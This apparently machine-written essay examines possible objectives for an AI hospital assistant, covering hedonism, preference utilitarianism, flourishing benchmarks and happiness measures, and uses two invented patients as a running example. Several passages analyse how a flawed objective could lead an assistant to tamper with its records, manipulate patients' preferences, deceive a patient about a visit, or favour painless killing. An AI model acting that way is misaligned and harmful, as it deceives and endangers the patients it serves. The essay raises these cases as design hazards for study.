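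There is no agreed test for whether a machine feels anything. Berg, in *Why Learning Requires Feeling*, claims that valence is identical to prediction error relative to a goal, which would mean that systems that learn by computing their progress have feelings. Butlin, in *Reinforcement learning and valenced conscious experience*, asks what a system needs besides consciousness to have valenced experiences, and initially suggests that its experiences must represent things as good or bad, to be obtained or avoided.

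*The Pain Axis* (2026) tries to separate representations of pain in language models from representations of negative experience in general. It reports that the models represent harm directed at themselves and act on it. This is relevant evidence because researchers also use behaviour, such as trade-offs between good and bad stimuli, to study pain in animals. But philosophers disagree about whether pain is a felt quality, a perception of bodily disturbance or a command to protect part of the body. A language model has no body, and a representation can affect its behaviour without feeling like anything.

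Thomas (2025), in *Qualia Optimization*, assumes for the sake of argument that AI agents have experiences and asks how to include them in an objective. (Qualia are individual conscious experiences, such as a particular pain.) The designer looks for a learning algorithm, and an interface between it and its environment, that maximise both how well the agent performs and how good its experiences are. Often no design will be best on both, so the designer has to decide how much performance to give up for better experiences.

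The harder problem is defining *q*. Suppose it is the total reward the agent receives. The designer can add a constant *c* to every reward and change the algorithm to subtract *c* whenever it uses a reward. The agent learns and acts exactly as before, but *q* can rise from 7 to 700. The result can also depend on how the computer reads its memory. In an example from Thomas, the same eight bits represent a reward of 164, −36 or 37, depending on the convention for reading them. An agent's feelings seem unlikely to depend on that convention.

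Thomas then tries reward prediction error, the difference between received and expected reward. This is a natural candidate because dopamine seems to signal such errors in primates. But adding a constant to the error and subtracting it before use inflates the score in the same way. Dopamine may also have more to do with wanting something than with liking it.

Some measures avoid this problem. One is the mutual information between an agent's observations and its actions, or how much each reveals about the other, but there is no obvious reason a high value should feel good. Another is reinforcement, the extent to which training makes the agent's recent actions more likely. This can be measured as the ratio of an action's new probability to its old one, which doesn't depend on how the computer stores the reward. Thomas reports that a bias towards reinforcement sometimes reduces performance only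 slightly, but concludes that no proposed measure is satisfactory.

If a hospital included a faulty measure of the assistant's feelings in its objective, that measure could outweigh Ana's and Ben's feelings without making anyone feel better. The assistant's feelings might matter if it had any, but the hospital should leave them out for now because nobody knows how to measure them.

### How much pain should count

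The expected pleasure and pain of the two patients, kept apart, show why the three plans are hard to rank.

| Plan | Pleasure | Pain | Pleasure minus pain |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12 | 9 | 3 |
| B | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| C | 9 | 8 | 1 |

Ben's pain under Plan A is 4 in the morning and 4 in the evening, plus 1 for the 1% chance that the evening is 100 points worse. Plan A is still best if we add everything up, but Plan B is best if the aim is to cause the least pain.

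We can write both objectives as special cases of one formula, with a weight *w* on pain:

$$\text{score} = \text{pleasure} - w \times \text{pain}$$

When *w* is 1, the formula gives the utilitarian total. Plan A scores 12 − 9*w* and Plan B scores 2, so they tie when *w* is 10/9, or about 1.11. Plan A wins at any lower weight and Plan B at any higher one, so counting pain an eighth more than pleasure is enough to change the decision from Plan A to Plan B.

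A weight on pain above 1 might correct for how people report feelings. If a pain that patients rate 4 is as bad as a pleasure they rate 8 is good, the designer should double the pain score before adding the two. When the scale is already correct, as in the invented case, a weight above 1 expresses the moral view that relieving a pain is more important than providing a pleasure of the same size.

Pleasure and pain may not share a natural scale. Reinforcement learning uses one number for both, but *Do Artificial Reinforcement-Learning Agents Matter Morally?* (2014) cites evidence that people have separate motivational systems for seeking and avoiding things. Neurons can't fire at a negative rate, so the brain presumably needs a second signal for very bad surprises. The two motives can also be hard to tell apart, since people eat both for pleasure and to avoid hunger. A designer who counted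 a meal as both a pleasure gained and a pain avoided might count one change in feeling twice.

The location of zero also matters. If every figure in the original table were six points too high, Ana's 6 would be a neutral feeling and Ben's 0 a pain of 6. The expected pain would be 21 under Plan A, 22 under B and 23 under C, so A would cause the least pain. The ranking by total feeling would not change, because every plan would lose 24 points. An objective that treats pain specially therefore requires knowing where pain begins, even when the group of people is fixed.

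### Minimising suffering

Some consequentialists give suffering so much weight that no pleasure can compensate for it. The case for this rests partly on urgency, since someone in agony needs help now, whereas someone who feels fine has no comparable complaint if we fail to make her feel wonderful. Edelman quotes Thomas Nagel's view that suffering is bad for everyone, "and not just for the sufferer", so one person's pain gives other people a reason to act.

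Another argument appeals to what sufferers want. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Hedonistic vs. Preference Utilitarianism* discusses how seemingly infinite preferences against suffering could lead to a negative-leaning utilitarianism, which gives priority to reducing suffering. A person under torture may want it to stop more than she wants any future pleasure. If we accept that preference, no later happiness could make up for the torture. But she may judge differently once she has recovered, so anyone making this argument has to explain why we should trust her earlier judgement over her later one.

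Giving all pain infinite weight would make a pinprick outweigh any amount of joy. A more plausible version gives infinite weight only to extreme suffering. An agent following it would reject Plan A because of the 1% chance of Ben's terrible evening, then choose B over C by total feeling. But real plans nearly always carry a tiny chance of extreme suffering. If any difference in that chance outweighs everything else, pleasures and ordinary pains will hardly ever affect a decision.

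The best-known objection to minimising suffering is that it would make an empty world the best outcome, since an empty world contains no pain. In *Suffering*, Metzinger (2016) derives six logical possibilities for minimising suffering, and any complete list has to include having nobody left to suffer. In the ward example, killing both patients painlessly in their sleep would score 0 for pain, the same as Plan B. If Plan B involved a sore arm from an injection, killing them would score better.

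One practical reply is that nobody could empty the world painlessly, and an attempt would probably cause enormous suffering. That is a good reason for a person not to try, but it is less reassuring to a designer, because the objective would still favour killing whenever the system predicted that the killing would be painless.

Some defenders accept that an empty world would be best and argue that it harms nobody, because nobody is there to miss the pleasures. They think the idea horrifies us because we imagine the fear and grief of people dying as the world is emptied. Critics can reply that someone who dies in their sleep before a good day loses something, even if they never know it.

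A designer could also forbid killing or count the patients' wish to go on living. Either would protect Ana and Ben, but forbidding killing means scoring actions as well as outcomes, and counting the wish to live adds something other than feelings to the target.

Giving pain a finite weight relative to pleasure keeps the objective hedonistic and avoids the worst of the empty-world objection, which is strongest against giving pleasure no weight at all. Even if pain counts ten times as much as pleasure, Plan B scores 2 and the painless killing scores 0. An empty world still scores higher than one with enough pain, but this is also true of the classic utilitarian total, which weights pain and pleasure equally and can fall below zero. That total also allows killing Ana and Ben painlessly if happier people would take their place.

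### Pleasure without a life

Even someone who knew the right weight might doubt that feelings are all that matter. Nozick's experience machine would let a person float in a tank while electrodes gave her the experience of writing a great novel or making a friend. If only feelings mattered, she should plug in for life. Nozick thought she shouldn't, because we want to do things and know people, not just have the experience of doing so. An assistant trained on feelings alone would use such a machine if the hospital had one, because giving both patients a 10 morning and evening would bring the total to 40, compared with 3 for Plan A.

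Hedonists reply that we may be reluctant to enter the experience machine for other reasons. We may worry that it will break down or that our families need us, and we tend to prefer whatever life we already have. People are much more likely to choose the machine if we tell them they are already in it.

Critics have changed the example to exclude these explanations. Suppose one woman lives a happy, accomplished life. Another is connected from birth to a machine that plays her a recording of all the first woman's experiences, with a little extra pleasure at the end. Hedonism implies that the second woman has the better life, and many people find this hard to believe. A hedonist can answer that the intuition that the first life is better is useful but inaccurate. People who chase pleasure directly tend to get less of it, so we enjoy life more if we value our friends and projects for their own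 sake.

Direct stimulation of the brain's reward centre, often called wireheading, produces pleasure without even the illusion of a life. *Utility function security in artificially intelligent agents* (Yampolskiy, 2013) studies the counterpart in machines, where a system interferes with its own reward signal. A hedonist can treat these cases differently. If the assistant changes its own records to show that Ben is happy, he feels no better, so the change has no value for a hedonist. If it stimulates Ben's brain and he feels pleasure, she has to count that as good, although she can object if it shortens his life or prevents greater pleasures later. She can also ask whether Ben enjoys the stimulation or only wants more of it, since wanting without liking has no value on her theory.

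*Why I Hope (Certain) Hedonic Utilitarians Don't Control the Long-term Future* argues that maximal pleasure might not involve happy lives. The two go together now because only living things feel pleasure. With more advanced technology, the most efficient way to produce pleasure might be to simulate the moment when a man's girlfriend accepts his proposal, and repeat it forever without simulating the preceding relationship. Simulated people who interact have to represent one another, which takes more computing power, so isolated minds might produce more pleasure with the same resources. The most efficient source could even be one butterfly's experience of sipping nectar, copied an astronomical number of times.

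A hedonist may reply that pleasure requires consciousness, and that consciousness may require memories, plans and a sense of oneself over time. Maximising pleasure would then produce something like human lives. The essay answers that this makes the value of the future depend on an uncertain fact about consciousness. If we would reject the butterflies even if they felt pleasure, then pleasure is not all we value. Similarly, if someone would stop maximising a country's income once it no longer made people better off, income is not what fundamentally matters to her.

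Some hedonists accept the butterflies. The essay calls that position absurd but consistent, as long as they do not promote it with images of happy people. Others might count pleasure only when it occurs in something like a human life. This avoids the objection, but it may exclude some animals' pleasures, and they would have to explain why the life matters. If it matters because lives contain something else worth having, pleasure is not the only good and the designer needs a broader target.

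## Satisfied preferences and well-being as the target

There are two broader alternatives to pleasure as a target. According to desire theories, a person's life goes well when she gets what she wants. According to objective-list theories, it goes well when it contains certain things, such as friendship, knowledge and health, that are good for her whether or not she enjoys or wants them.

### Getting what one wants

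Preference utilitarianism ranks outcomes by how well they satisfy everyone's preferences. A person's preferences can be satisfied without her knowing it. For example, most parents would rather have a living child they wrongly believe is dead than a dead child they wrongly believe is alive and happy. A hedonist would say the parent is better off with the comforting false belief, while a desire theorist would say she is better off if the child is alive, because that is what she wants. Desire theorists can also explain why people refuse Nozick's experience machine, since most of us want things other than our own experiences.

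The Center on Long-Term Risk supports preference utilitarianism by imagining a universe whose only inhabitant, Chris, cares only about building domino towers. Nothing mattered in this universe before Chris existed, but now the towers do. Then Dorothy arrives, whose only goal is to prevent domino towers. She wants this twice as strongly as Chris wants to build them, so the best outcome has no towers. Preference utilitarianism applies the same reasoning to any number of individuals.

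### A formula for satisfied preferences

This argument assumes that we know who has preferences and what those preferences are. Oesterheld (2018), in *Formalizing Preference Utilitarianism in Physical World Models*, tries to do without that assumption. He explains his motive in an essay on the website Reducing Suffering. He argues that a powerful machine would apply its moral principle literally, so critics can reject most principles by naming a result that nobody wants, such as a dictatorship or killing people for their organs, but a preference utilitarian machine would not bring about such a result. He rejects hedonism as a target because he thinks pleasure and pain cannot be defined for every kind of agent without relying on preferences.

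Economists usually place agents outside the world they model and give each one a utility function, which assigns a higher number to an outcome the more the agent prefers it. Real people are physical objects, and the laws of physics don't specify which objects are agents or what they want. Oesterheld therefore starts with a cellular automaton, a simple physical world made of cells that are each in one of a few states, such as on or off. A rule determines the states of all the cells at each moment from their states at the moment before. A history, *h*, is the whole sequence of these states. A structure is the pattern in some finite set of cells. People and rocks in such a world would both be very large structures.

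The next step is to infer what a structure wants. If we met a strange organism, we might put it in different environments and see what it brought about in each. Oesterheld turns this idea into a question about probability. Suppose someone wanted to maximise a utility function *u*. How likely is it that they would have chosen this structure, *x*, to do it? Bayes' theorem then gives the probability that *u* is the structure's goal:

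$$P(u \mid x) = \frac{P(x \mid u)\,P(u)}{P(x)}$$

*P*(*x* | *u*) is high when *x* is unusually good at maximising *u*. For example, almost any structure increases entropy, a measure of disorder, so someone who wanted more entropy would have no special reason to choose a rock, and we shouldn't conclude that rocks want disorder. *P*(*u*) is the plausibility of the goal before we look at the structure. Oesterheld suggests making simple goals more probable, which counts against contrived ones, such as the goal that a rock should lie exactly where this rock lies. Dividing by *P*(*x*) makes the probabilities of all the possible goals add up to 1.

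Suppose we infer what Ben wants from one choice instead of from his whole physical structure. He wants either a good evening or a day without pain, and we initially think these equally likely. He then chooses Plan C, which someone who wanted a good evening would choose with a probability of 0.8, and someone who wanted a painless day with a probability of 0.1. The probability that Ben wants a good evening therefore rises from 0.5 to 0.8 ÷ (0.8 + 0.1), or about 0.89.

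A structure's welfare is the sum of the utilities that the history has under every possible goal, each weighted by the probability of that goal:

$$U_x(h) = \sum_u P(u \mid x)\,u(h)$$

Suppose the utility function for a good evening gives Plan C a 1 and Plan B a 0, and the one for a painless day gives the reverse. Ben's welfare is then 0.89 under Plan C and 0.11 under Plan B. To rank whole histories, Oesterheld adds up the welfare of every structure at every moment. He doesn't need to exclude purposeless structures such as rocks, because he expects them to have a high probability only for utility functions that give every history the same number, and such functions never affect a choice.

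Nobody could carry out this calculation. The measure of simplicity is incomputable, the infinite sums may have no definite value, and applying the formula to the real world would require information about every particle. Better computers would not solve some of the other problems. Doubling *u* doubles a person's weight in the total without changing their preferences, and Oesterheld sets aside the problem of comparing different people. The total also includes overlapping structures, such as Ben and Ben without his left hand, so it is unclear how many times Ben counts.

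Oesterheld also worries that trivial agents with trivial preferences could dominate the total. Center on Long-Term Risk would give a thermostat's "preference" for a certain temperature some weight, but so little that frustrating ten million thermostats is better than leaving one mouse to shiver for 30 seconds. That judgement seems reasonable, but it comes from intuition, not from the formula.

### Believing that one has what one wants

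Oesterheld, in *Towards a Formalization of Hedonic Well-being in Physicalist World Models*, changes one term to turn the formula into a form of hedonism. On this view, a person is well off to the extent that she believes her preferences are satisfied. The formula replaces the utility of the actual history with the utility we would expect if we knew only her physical state, including her memories:

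$$H_x = \sum_u P(u \mid x)\,\mathbb{E}[u(h) \mid x]$$

His example is a woman whose main goal in life is to preserve the environment. She has read about it, visited the Arctic and talked to experts. If her memories indicate that the environment is in a bad state, she is unhappy according to the formula. If a forest she believes was lost has survived, her preferences are better satisfied than she thinks, but *H* does not change.

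The formula assumes that people draw the right conclusions from everything their brains record. Oesterheld describes a driver who knows accident rates that imply a 0.01% chance of dying in a crash next year. The driver thinks he drives better than average and puts his own chance at 0.0001%, so he is happier than the formula implies. The formula also gives old beliefs as much weight as new ones, although the joy of winning a lottery fades. Oesterheld suggests giving more weight to recent changes in belief, or to the beliefs a person is currently thinking about.

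The difference between *U* and *H* matters to a designer because it is often easier to make someone believe something than to make it true. Suppose Ben wants his daughter to visit. An assistant that maximises *H* could raise his score by convincing him that she is on her way, whereas one that maximises *U* would have to get her to visit.

### Scoring the plans by the patients' rankings

A hospital can't infer its patients' preferences from particles, but it can ask them to rank the three plans. Suppose it gives a plan 2 points for each first place, 1 for each second place and 0 for each third.

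| Plan | Points from Ana | Points from Ben | Total points | Total expected feeling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 0 | 2 | 3 |
| B | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| C | 1 | 2 | 3 | 1 |

Plan C wins, although its total feeling is the lowest. One reason is that the points don't reflect how strongly each patient prefers one plan to another. Ana feels 9 units better under Plan A than under Plan C, but this gives Plan A only one extra point.

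The other reason is that Ben puts Plan C first, even though his feelings add up to −2 under Plan C and 0 under Plan B. If he had ranked the plans by his total feeling, they would have tied at 2 points each. Ignoring strength therefore removes Plan A's lead, and Ben's preference for Plan C breaks the tie.

He may have a good reason, since Plan C might mean going without a morning sedative so that he is awake for his daughter's visit. A hedonist counts the pleasure of the visit, which the table already includes in his evening score of 4, while a desire theorist counts the fact that he gets to see her.

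The hospital could learn more by asking about gambles. If Ben is indifferent between Plan B and a gamble with a 30% chance of Plan C and a 70% chance of Plan A, then Plan B lies 30% of the way from his worst plan to his best. This measures the gaps in Ben's ranking, but not how they compare with the gaps in Ana's.

### Whether every preference should count

Suppose Ben puts Plan C first only because nobody told him how bad the morning would be. Following his ranking would not benefit him. Many preference utilitarians reply that the preferences that count are idealised ones, meaning what a person would want if he knew more, had more experience and reflected more carefully.

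Center on Long-Term Risk leans towards this view but admits that different ways of idealising a preference can give different results. The hospital could describe the pain to Ben, or let him live through such a morning and then ask him again. The description might leave his ranking unchanged, while the experience might lead him to put Plan B first and Plan C second, which would make the three plans tie. Center on Long-Term Risk suggests that a person's reaction during an experience should arguably count for more than his prediction or memory of it. But if the hospital overrides Ben's stated choice for this reason, it gives up some of the respect for autonomy that makes preferences an attractive target.

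To idealise a preference, we also need to know the reasons behind it. Sotala (2016), in *Defining Human Values for Value Learners*, objects that economists treat preferences as black boxes that turn a situation into a choice, without explaining why the person chooses it. For example, American law once gave landowners control of the space above their land to an indefinite height. After the aeroplane was invented, Congress made the airways public, and the Supreme Court upheld this in 1946. The change probably took away little that landowners cared about, but we can only judge this if we know why they wanted the space.

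Choices can also mislead us about what people want. In an experiment that Sotala cites, children point to one of two trays and receive the treats from the other. Three-year-olds often point to the tray with five treats and get two, even though they understand the rule. An algorithm might infer from these choices that they like having fewer treats. Sotala proposes defining values as concepts that people formed from rewarding situations and that now evoke feelings themselves. He prioritises what people like over what they merely want, which moves the target back towards hedonism.

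Malicious preferences raise a different problem. Ana ranks Plan A first, Plan C second and Plan B third. This ranking follows her own total feeling, but it also follows Ben's pain from most to least, which is 9 under A, 6 under C and 0 under B. If Ana wanted Ben to suffer, she would give the hospital the same ranking. Simple preference utilitarianism counts it equally whichever motive she has. Its defenders can say that a victim's preference will usually be stronger than a sadist's, but enough sadists could still outweigh one victim. A designer could exclude preferences for other people's suffering, but would then need to know Ana's motives and make a moral judgement about which preferences should count.

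People also stop wanting what they can't have, and philosophers call the resulting preferences adaptive. A patient who has spent years without visitors may no longer care whether anyone comes. More information may not change her mind, since she knows what a visit is like. We could ask what she would want after a year of regular visits, but that year would give her new preferences, and it isn't obvious why they should override the ones she has now.

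### When the system can change what people want

An assistant that talks to patients can also change their preferences. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) studies this with a version of the standard reinforcement learning model in which people's preferences change and the system can influence them. It finds that methods that assume fixed preferences may implicitly reward a system for influencing people in ways they may not truly want.

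If the assistant persuades Ben to rank Plan A first, Plan A scores 4 points, more than any plan scored under the original rankings, but Ben's expected total feeling under it is still −9. The argument that a preference utilitarian machine would never do what nobody wants therefore offers little protection here, because the machine can persuade somebody to want it.

The designer could count only the preferences Ben had at the start. The assistant would then gain nothing by persuading him, but it would also ignore what he learns. If a doctor explained how painful the morning would be and he switched to Plan B, his old ranking would still count.

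Philosophers face the same problem with ordinary lives. Suppose a girl wants to be a firefighter but would naturally grow up wanting to teach. If she became a drug addict instead, she would have stronger desires that are easier to satisfy. If we add up whatever desires are satisfied in each future, addiction could count as her best one. One alternative is to count only the desires she has or has had in every future we are comparing. This excludes the addict's cravings, but also her wish to teach.

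*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* compares eight definitions of alignment that allow for changing preferences. All of them either tend to cause undesirable influence or make the system too risk-averse. Choosing a suitable length of time over which the system optimises may reduce unwanted influence, but only partly.

### Lists of goods

An objective-list theorist can say what is wrong with the addict's future without consulting the addict's desires, because that future probably contains less friendship, knowledge and achievement. The theorist can also say that the patient without visitors is missing something, even if the patient disagrees, and that someone whose strongest desire is a joyless compulsion to count blades of grass would be better off wanting something else.

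The main objection to objective list theories is that they count things as good for a person even if she does not want them. A hermit who dislikes company does not seem to benefit from friends who keep interrupting his solitude. Some theorists therefore hold that an item on the list is good for a person only if she appreciates it.

To score the three plans, a list theorist would need facts that aren't in the table, such as whether Ben sees his daughter. She would also need to decide how much pain the visit is worth. Several groups have recently made such decisions explicitly in order to evaluate AI systems.

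### Measuring AI systems by human flourishing

*Measuring AI Alignment with Human Flourishing* (Hilliard, Jagadeesh and colleagues, 2025) presents a benchmark developed under the direction of the company Gloo. It covers seven dimensions: character, relationships, happiness, meaning, health, finances and faith. The first five come from Tyler VanderWeele of Harvard, who chose them because almost everyone wants them for their own sake. Finances are on the list because they help people sustain the rest.

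VanderWeele treats religious community as a route to flourishing, not as a part of it. Hilliard and colleagues added faith as a dimension of flourishing, partly because research by the Barna Group found that people with an active church life tend to flourish more. This is evidence only that faith helps people flourish. They also cite a survey in which married and better-educated people report greater well-being, but they don't make marriage or education separate dimensions. Their better argument is that many religious people regard communion with God as central to a good life.

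The benchmark has 1,229 questions. More than three-quarters have a correct answer, and many of these come from existing tests. The rest ask for advice, and other language models grade the answers while playing the part of experts in each dimension. The overall score is the geometric mean of the seven dimension scores *s*:

$$\text{score} = \left(s_1 \times s_2 \times \cdots \times s_7\right)^{1/7}$$

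Hilliard and colleagues chose the geometric mean so that a high score in one dimension could not hide a low score in another, but it does this less well than they hoped. OpenAI's o3 had the highest overall score of the 28 models, 72, with 88 for finances and only 43 for faith. The ordinary average of its seven scores is 73, so using the geometric mean made little difference. A zero in any dimension would make the overall score zero, but high scores elsewhere can largely make up for a 43. Leaving out faith would have raised o3's overall score to 78.

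The benchmark also grades advice without checking whether anyone took it or benefited. A model trained to score well on it would therefore not have a consequentialist objective, even though the benchmark is about human well-being.

Skytland, Parsons and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Artificial Intelligence Through a Christian Understanding of Human Flourishing*, show how much a model's score depends on who writes the criteria. They tested 20 models on a revised set of 807 questions and graded the answers twice, once by general criteria and once by Christian ones. The average score was 78 under the general criteria and 61 under the Christian ones. The average faith score fell from 79 to 48, while the average health score fell only from 80 to 75. When a user asked how to forgive a friend, advice to keep a journal and see a therapist scored lower than advice that cited Scripture and recommended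 prayer.

The models' ranking also changed. Two versions of xAI's Grok tied for first under the general criteria with 85 but scored 63 under the Christian criteria, where a Qwen3 model led with 70. Skytland and colleagues say that a score measures agreement with a particular outlook, not absolute correctness. A developer choosing between these models would first have to decide whose idea of flourishing to use.

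In *Optimising for Flourishing*, Ruan, Teubner and Bremen (2026) propose measuring what happens to people after an organisation adopts an AI system. Their six dimensions are physical, emotional, financial, relational, spiritual and planetary well-being. They combine surveys with records such as sickness absence and air quality. These records need interpretation, since greater use of mental-health services could mean that more people are distressed or that more of them can get help.

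Overall flourishing, *F*, is a weighted sum of the six dimensions. The return on flourishing is the change in *F* divided by the resources spent. Ruan and colleagues also suggest a reward for AI systems:

$$R = \alpha\,\Pi + \beta F$$

Here Π is a conventional goal such as profit or engagement, and α and β are weights. Under this sum alone, a large enough profit could compensate for any amount of loneliness. The proposal therefore adds conditions for expanding the use of a system. Overall flourishing must rise, no important dimension may fall below an agreed threshold, and no group that the system substantially affects may suffer an unacceptable loss. The result must also hold under different weights and measures, and the system must do at least as well as any feasible alternative.

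In a hypothetical example from Ruan and colleagues, a company's new AI system raises output by 15% and cuts errors by 12%, but its workers lose autonomy, financial security and meaning in their work. Under their framework, the company would have to redesign the system before expanding it. Ruan and colleagues want the people affected to help set the weights and thresholds, rather than leave them to the company alone. Nobody has yet tested the framework in the field, and they warn against treating it as a ready-made reward function.

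The choice of threshold alone can decide which plan is selected. If the hospital required that no patient's expected feeling fall below −3 in the morning or the evening, only Plan B would qualify. With a threshold of −5, Plan A would also qualify and would be selected for its higher total feeling. If Ben had a say in setting the threshold, he could object that both thresholds rule out Plan C, which he wants.

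## How measures of happiness relate to the feelings beneath them

The tables for Ana and Ben list the valence of each feeling, but hospitals don't have figures like these. They have survey answers, charts and records of what patients asked for, which they must turn into a number for the assistant to maximise. This number is a derived measure, a quantity that someone computes from feelings or uses in place of them. A hospital that fully accepts hedonism could still cause more pain if its measure rises when patients feel worse.

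### Three kinds of derived measure

Some derived measures are calculated from the feelings themselves, such as a total, an average or a rate of change. A total leaves out the order of the feelings. An average also leaves out how long they lasted, so an hour at a steady 4 and a week at a steady 4 get the same score. A rate of change leaves out the level, so a patient who goes from −9 to −8 counts as improving as much as one who goes from 7 to 8.

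Life satisfaction is a separate judgement in which a person rates her life as a whole, usually from 0 to 10. Her feelings may influence the rating, but so may her savings, her marriage and her sister's achievements, and the rating does not show how much each contributed. Gao and Edelman (2016) make this distinction in *Between Pleasure and Contentment* by contrasting the question "How happy are you right now?" with a question about life in general.

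Gao and Edelman also simulated populations of foraging agents. Each agent's longer-term happiness depended on the average of its recent happiness and on how fast that happiness was rising or falling, with separate weights for rises and falls. Where there was food and no poison, agents that gave rises more weight than falls tended to do better and leave more offspring. If evolution shaped human satisfaction in a similar way, we should expect a person's satisfaction to be useful to her, but not necessarily to summarise accurately how she has felt.

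Researchers take other derived measures, such as choices, mood reports, and activity in a brain or an artificial network, as signals of a feeling. Something other than the feeling may produce the signal. Ben might ask for a painkiller because he is in pain, or because the night nurse is slow and he wants to have one ready. The same report can also mean different things from different people. The Happier Lives Institute, which studies self-reported well-being, asks whether one person's 6 out of 10 is the same as another's, and notes that there has been little research on how people arrive at such ratings.

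The economists Bernheim, Kim and Taubinsky argue that choices can mismeasure welfare because people's preferences depend on which options are available. They add that happiness and satisfaction are not "sufficient statistics" for welfare, meaning that two situations can score the same on both and still not be equally good for the person.

Hospitals often combine several of these measures. An average of patients' hourly mood reports, for example, has the faults of both reports and averages.

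### Improvement, peaks and endings

Two simple calculations on the feelings in the original table reverse the ranking of the three plans. One is the improvement from morning to evening. The other is the peak-and-end rule, which averages the most intense moment of an experience and its last moment, and ignores how long it lasted.

| Plan | Total feeling | Improvement | Peak-and-end score |
|---|---|---|---|
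| A | 3 | −1 | 1 |
| B | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| C | 1 | 17 | 4 |

Plan C improves Ana's day by 7 and Ben's by 10, but only because their mornings are bad. If the assistant lowered Ben's morning from −6 to −16, the plan's total improvement would rise from 17 to 27.

Under Plan C, Ana's most intense feeling is her evening 5, which is also her last, so her peak-and-end score is 5. Ben's most intense feeling is −6 and his last is 4, so he scores −1. Under Plan A, Ana scores 6. Ben scores −4, or −104 if his evening goes badly, so his expected score is −5.

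People's memories seem to follow something like the peak-and-end rule, which rates an experience by its most intense moment and its end, though nobody would choose that rule as a theory of what is good. In a 1993 paper, *When More Pain Is Preferred to Less*, Daniel Kahneman and colleagues had 32 students each hold one hand in painfully cold water, at 14 °C, for 60 seconds. In another trial, the students held the other hand in water at 14 °C for 60 seconds, then kept it there for 30 more seconds while the experimenters slowly warmed the water to 15 °C, which most of them still found unpleasant. The students then chose which trial to repeat, and 22 of them (69%) chose the longer one.

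Suppose the discomfort of the 14 °C water rates −8 and eases steadily to −6 during the extra half-minute. The short trial has a peak-and-end score of −8 and the long trial −7, so the long one scores better. Multiplying discomfort by time instead gives 480 units of discomfort for the short trial and 690 for the long one.

The students probably chose by memories that gave little weight to duration. They may instead have valued a gentler ending enough to accept the extra discomfort, but this is less likely because the short trial ends with the hand out of the water, which is gentler still.

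This matters for a hospital that wants to respect informed preferences. To correct Ben's ignorance, the hospital could let him live through a Plan C morning and then ask him to rank the plans again. But if he answers in the evening, he answers from memory, and a pleasant evening may keep him from remembering much of how the morning felt. Asking him every hour would avoid this.

Memories matter to a hedonist because they affect later feelings. A patient who remembers a procedure as dreadful may dread the next one or refuse it. The resulting feelings belong in the total, with their own intensity and duration, but they don't justify replacing the total with the memory.

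### Income, life evaluation and daily feeling

Studies of income show that life satisfaction and daily feelings can diverge, and that much of the divergence can come from the questions asked. In 2010 Kahneman and the economist Angus Deaton analysed more than 450,000 responses to a daily survey of Americans. People rated their lives on a ladder from 0 to 10 and said whether they had experienced a lot of feelings such as happiness, enjoyment and worry the day before. Ladder ratings kept rising with income, by a similar amount for each doubling. Daily feelings also improved with income, but only up to about $75,000 a year.

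In 2021 Matthew Killingsworth reported instead that feelings kept improving with income well beyond $75,000. He used a phone app that prompted about 33,000 working American adults at random moments to rate how they felt on a continuous scale from very bad to very good, and collected some 1.7 million reports.

Killingsworth and Kahneman then reanalysed the data together in a 2023 paper, with Barbara Mellers as a mediator. They found the levelling-off in Killingsworth's data, but only among the unhappiest people, roughly the bottom fifth, whose feelings stopped improving once their income reached about $100,000. For most people feelings kept improving steadily with income, and among the happiest they improved faster at high incomes.

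Their explanation is that the 2010 study had in effect measured unhappiness. Most people could truthfully answer that they had been happy the day before, so its questions separated unhappy people from everyone else but could not separate the contented from the delighted.

Life evaluation and daily feeling are still different, but the reanalysis removes much of the evidence that money improves one and not the other. It also points to a risk for the hospital. If the hospital asks patients in a survey only whether they were in pain yesterday, an assistant that reduces Ben's pain from 6 to 2 gets no credit, because he still answers yes.

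### An equation for momentary happiness

Psychologists have also tried to predict how happy someone will say she is at a given moment. Rutledge, Skandali and colleagues (2014), in *A computational and neural model of momentary subjective well-being*, had people choose repeatedly between a sure reward and a gamble, and asked them every few trials how happy they were. Their equation is:

$$\text{Happiness}(t) = w_0 + w_1\sum_{j=1}^{t}\gamma^{t-j}\,CR_j + w_2\sum_{j=1}^{t}\gamma^{t-j}\,EV_j + w_3\sum_{j=1}^{t}\gamma^{t-j}\,RPE_j$$

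The terms are as follows:

- *w*₀ is the person's baseline mood.
- *CR* is the sure reward, on trials where she took it.
- *EV* is the average payoff of the gamble, on trials where she gambled.
- *RPE* is the reward prediction error, the gamble's outcome minus its average payoff.
- γ, between 0 and 1, is a forgetting factor. At 0.6, an event counts for 0.6 of its original weight one trial later and for 0.08 after five.
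- *w*₁, *w*₂ and *w*₃ show how strongly each kind of event affects her ratings.

Daswani and Leike (2015), in *A Definition of Happiness for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, report fitted weights of 0.52 for sure rewards, 0.35 for expected values and 0.8 for prediction errors. They also describe a typical trial, a choice between a sure 30 points and an even chance of 0 or 72. The gamble's average payoff is 36. If the player gambles and wins, the equation adds 0.35 × 36 + 0.8 × 36, or 41.4, to her happiness. If she gambles and gets nothing, it adds 0.35 × 36 − 0.8 × 36, or −16.2. She has lost no points, yet her happiness falls below where it would have been without the trial. (The units are arbitrary, so only comparisons between these figures mean anything.)

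Prediction errors average zero over many fair gambles, so gambling adds 12.6 on average, while the sure 30 points add 15.6. An assistant that maximised this player's momentary happiness would therefore steer her towards the sure reward, and one that maximised her points would steer her towards the gamble.

The equation has held up well. Rutledge and colleagues repeated the experiment with 18,420 people and again found that recent expectations and prediction errors, rather than current earnings, explained momentary happiness. The entry in FORRT's atlas of replications, *A computational and neural model of momentary subjective well-being*, records that a preregistered 2021 study by Vanhasbroeck and colleagues mostly confirmed the results. *Dissociable roles of reward prediction error in the contrasting mood dynamics* adds a term for gradual drift in mood. It reports that the equation accounts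 for about two-thirds of the variation in ratings in one laboratory dataset and two online ones, and for just under half in a clinical one.

These figures describe how one person's mood rises and falls during a short game. Researchers often rescale each person's ratings to the same average and spread before fitting the equation, which removes differences in how happy people are overall. The equation can then help predict whether Ben will feel better after lunch than before it, but not whether he is happier than Ana.

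### Whether reward size matters

In Rutledge and colleagues' game, larger prizes tend to be more surprising. Blain and Rutledge (2020), in *Momentary subjective well-being depends on learning and not reward*, separated the size of a prize from how surprising it was. Their 75 participants repeatedly chose which of two cars would win a race. Each car displayed its prize for winning, which varied at random, but participants had to learn from experience which car was more likely to win. In the stable version, the same car won 80% of the time. In the volatile version, the better car changed every 20 races.

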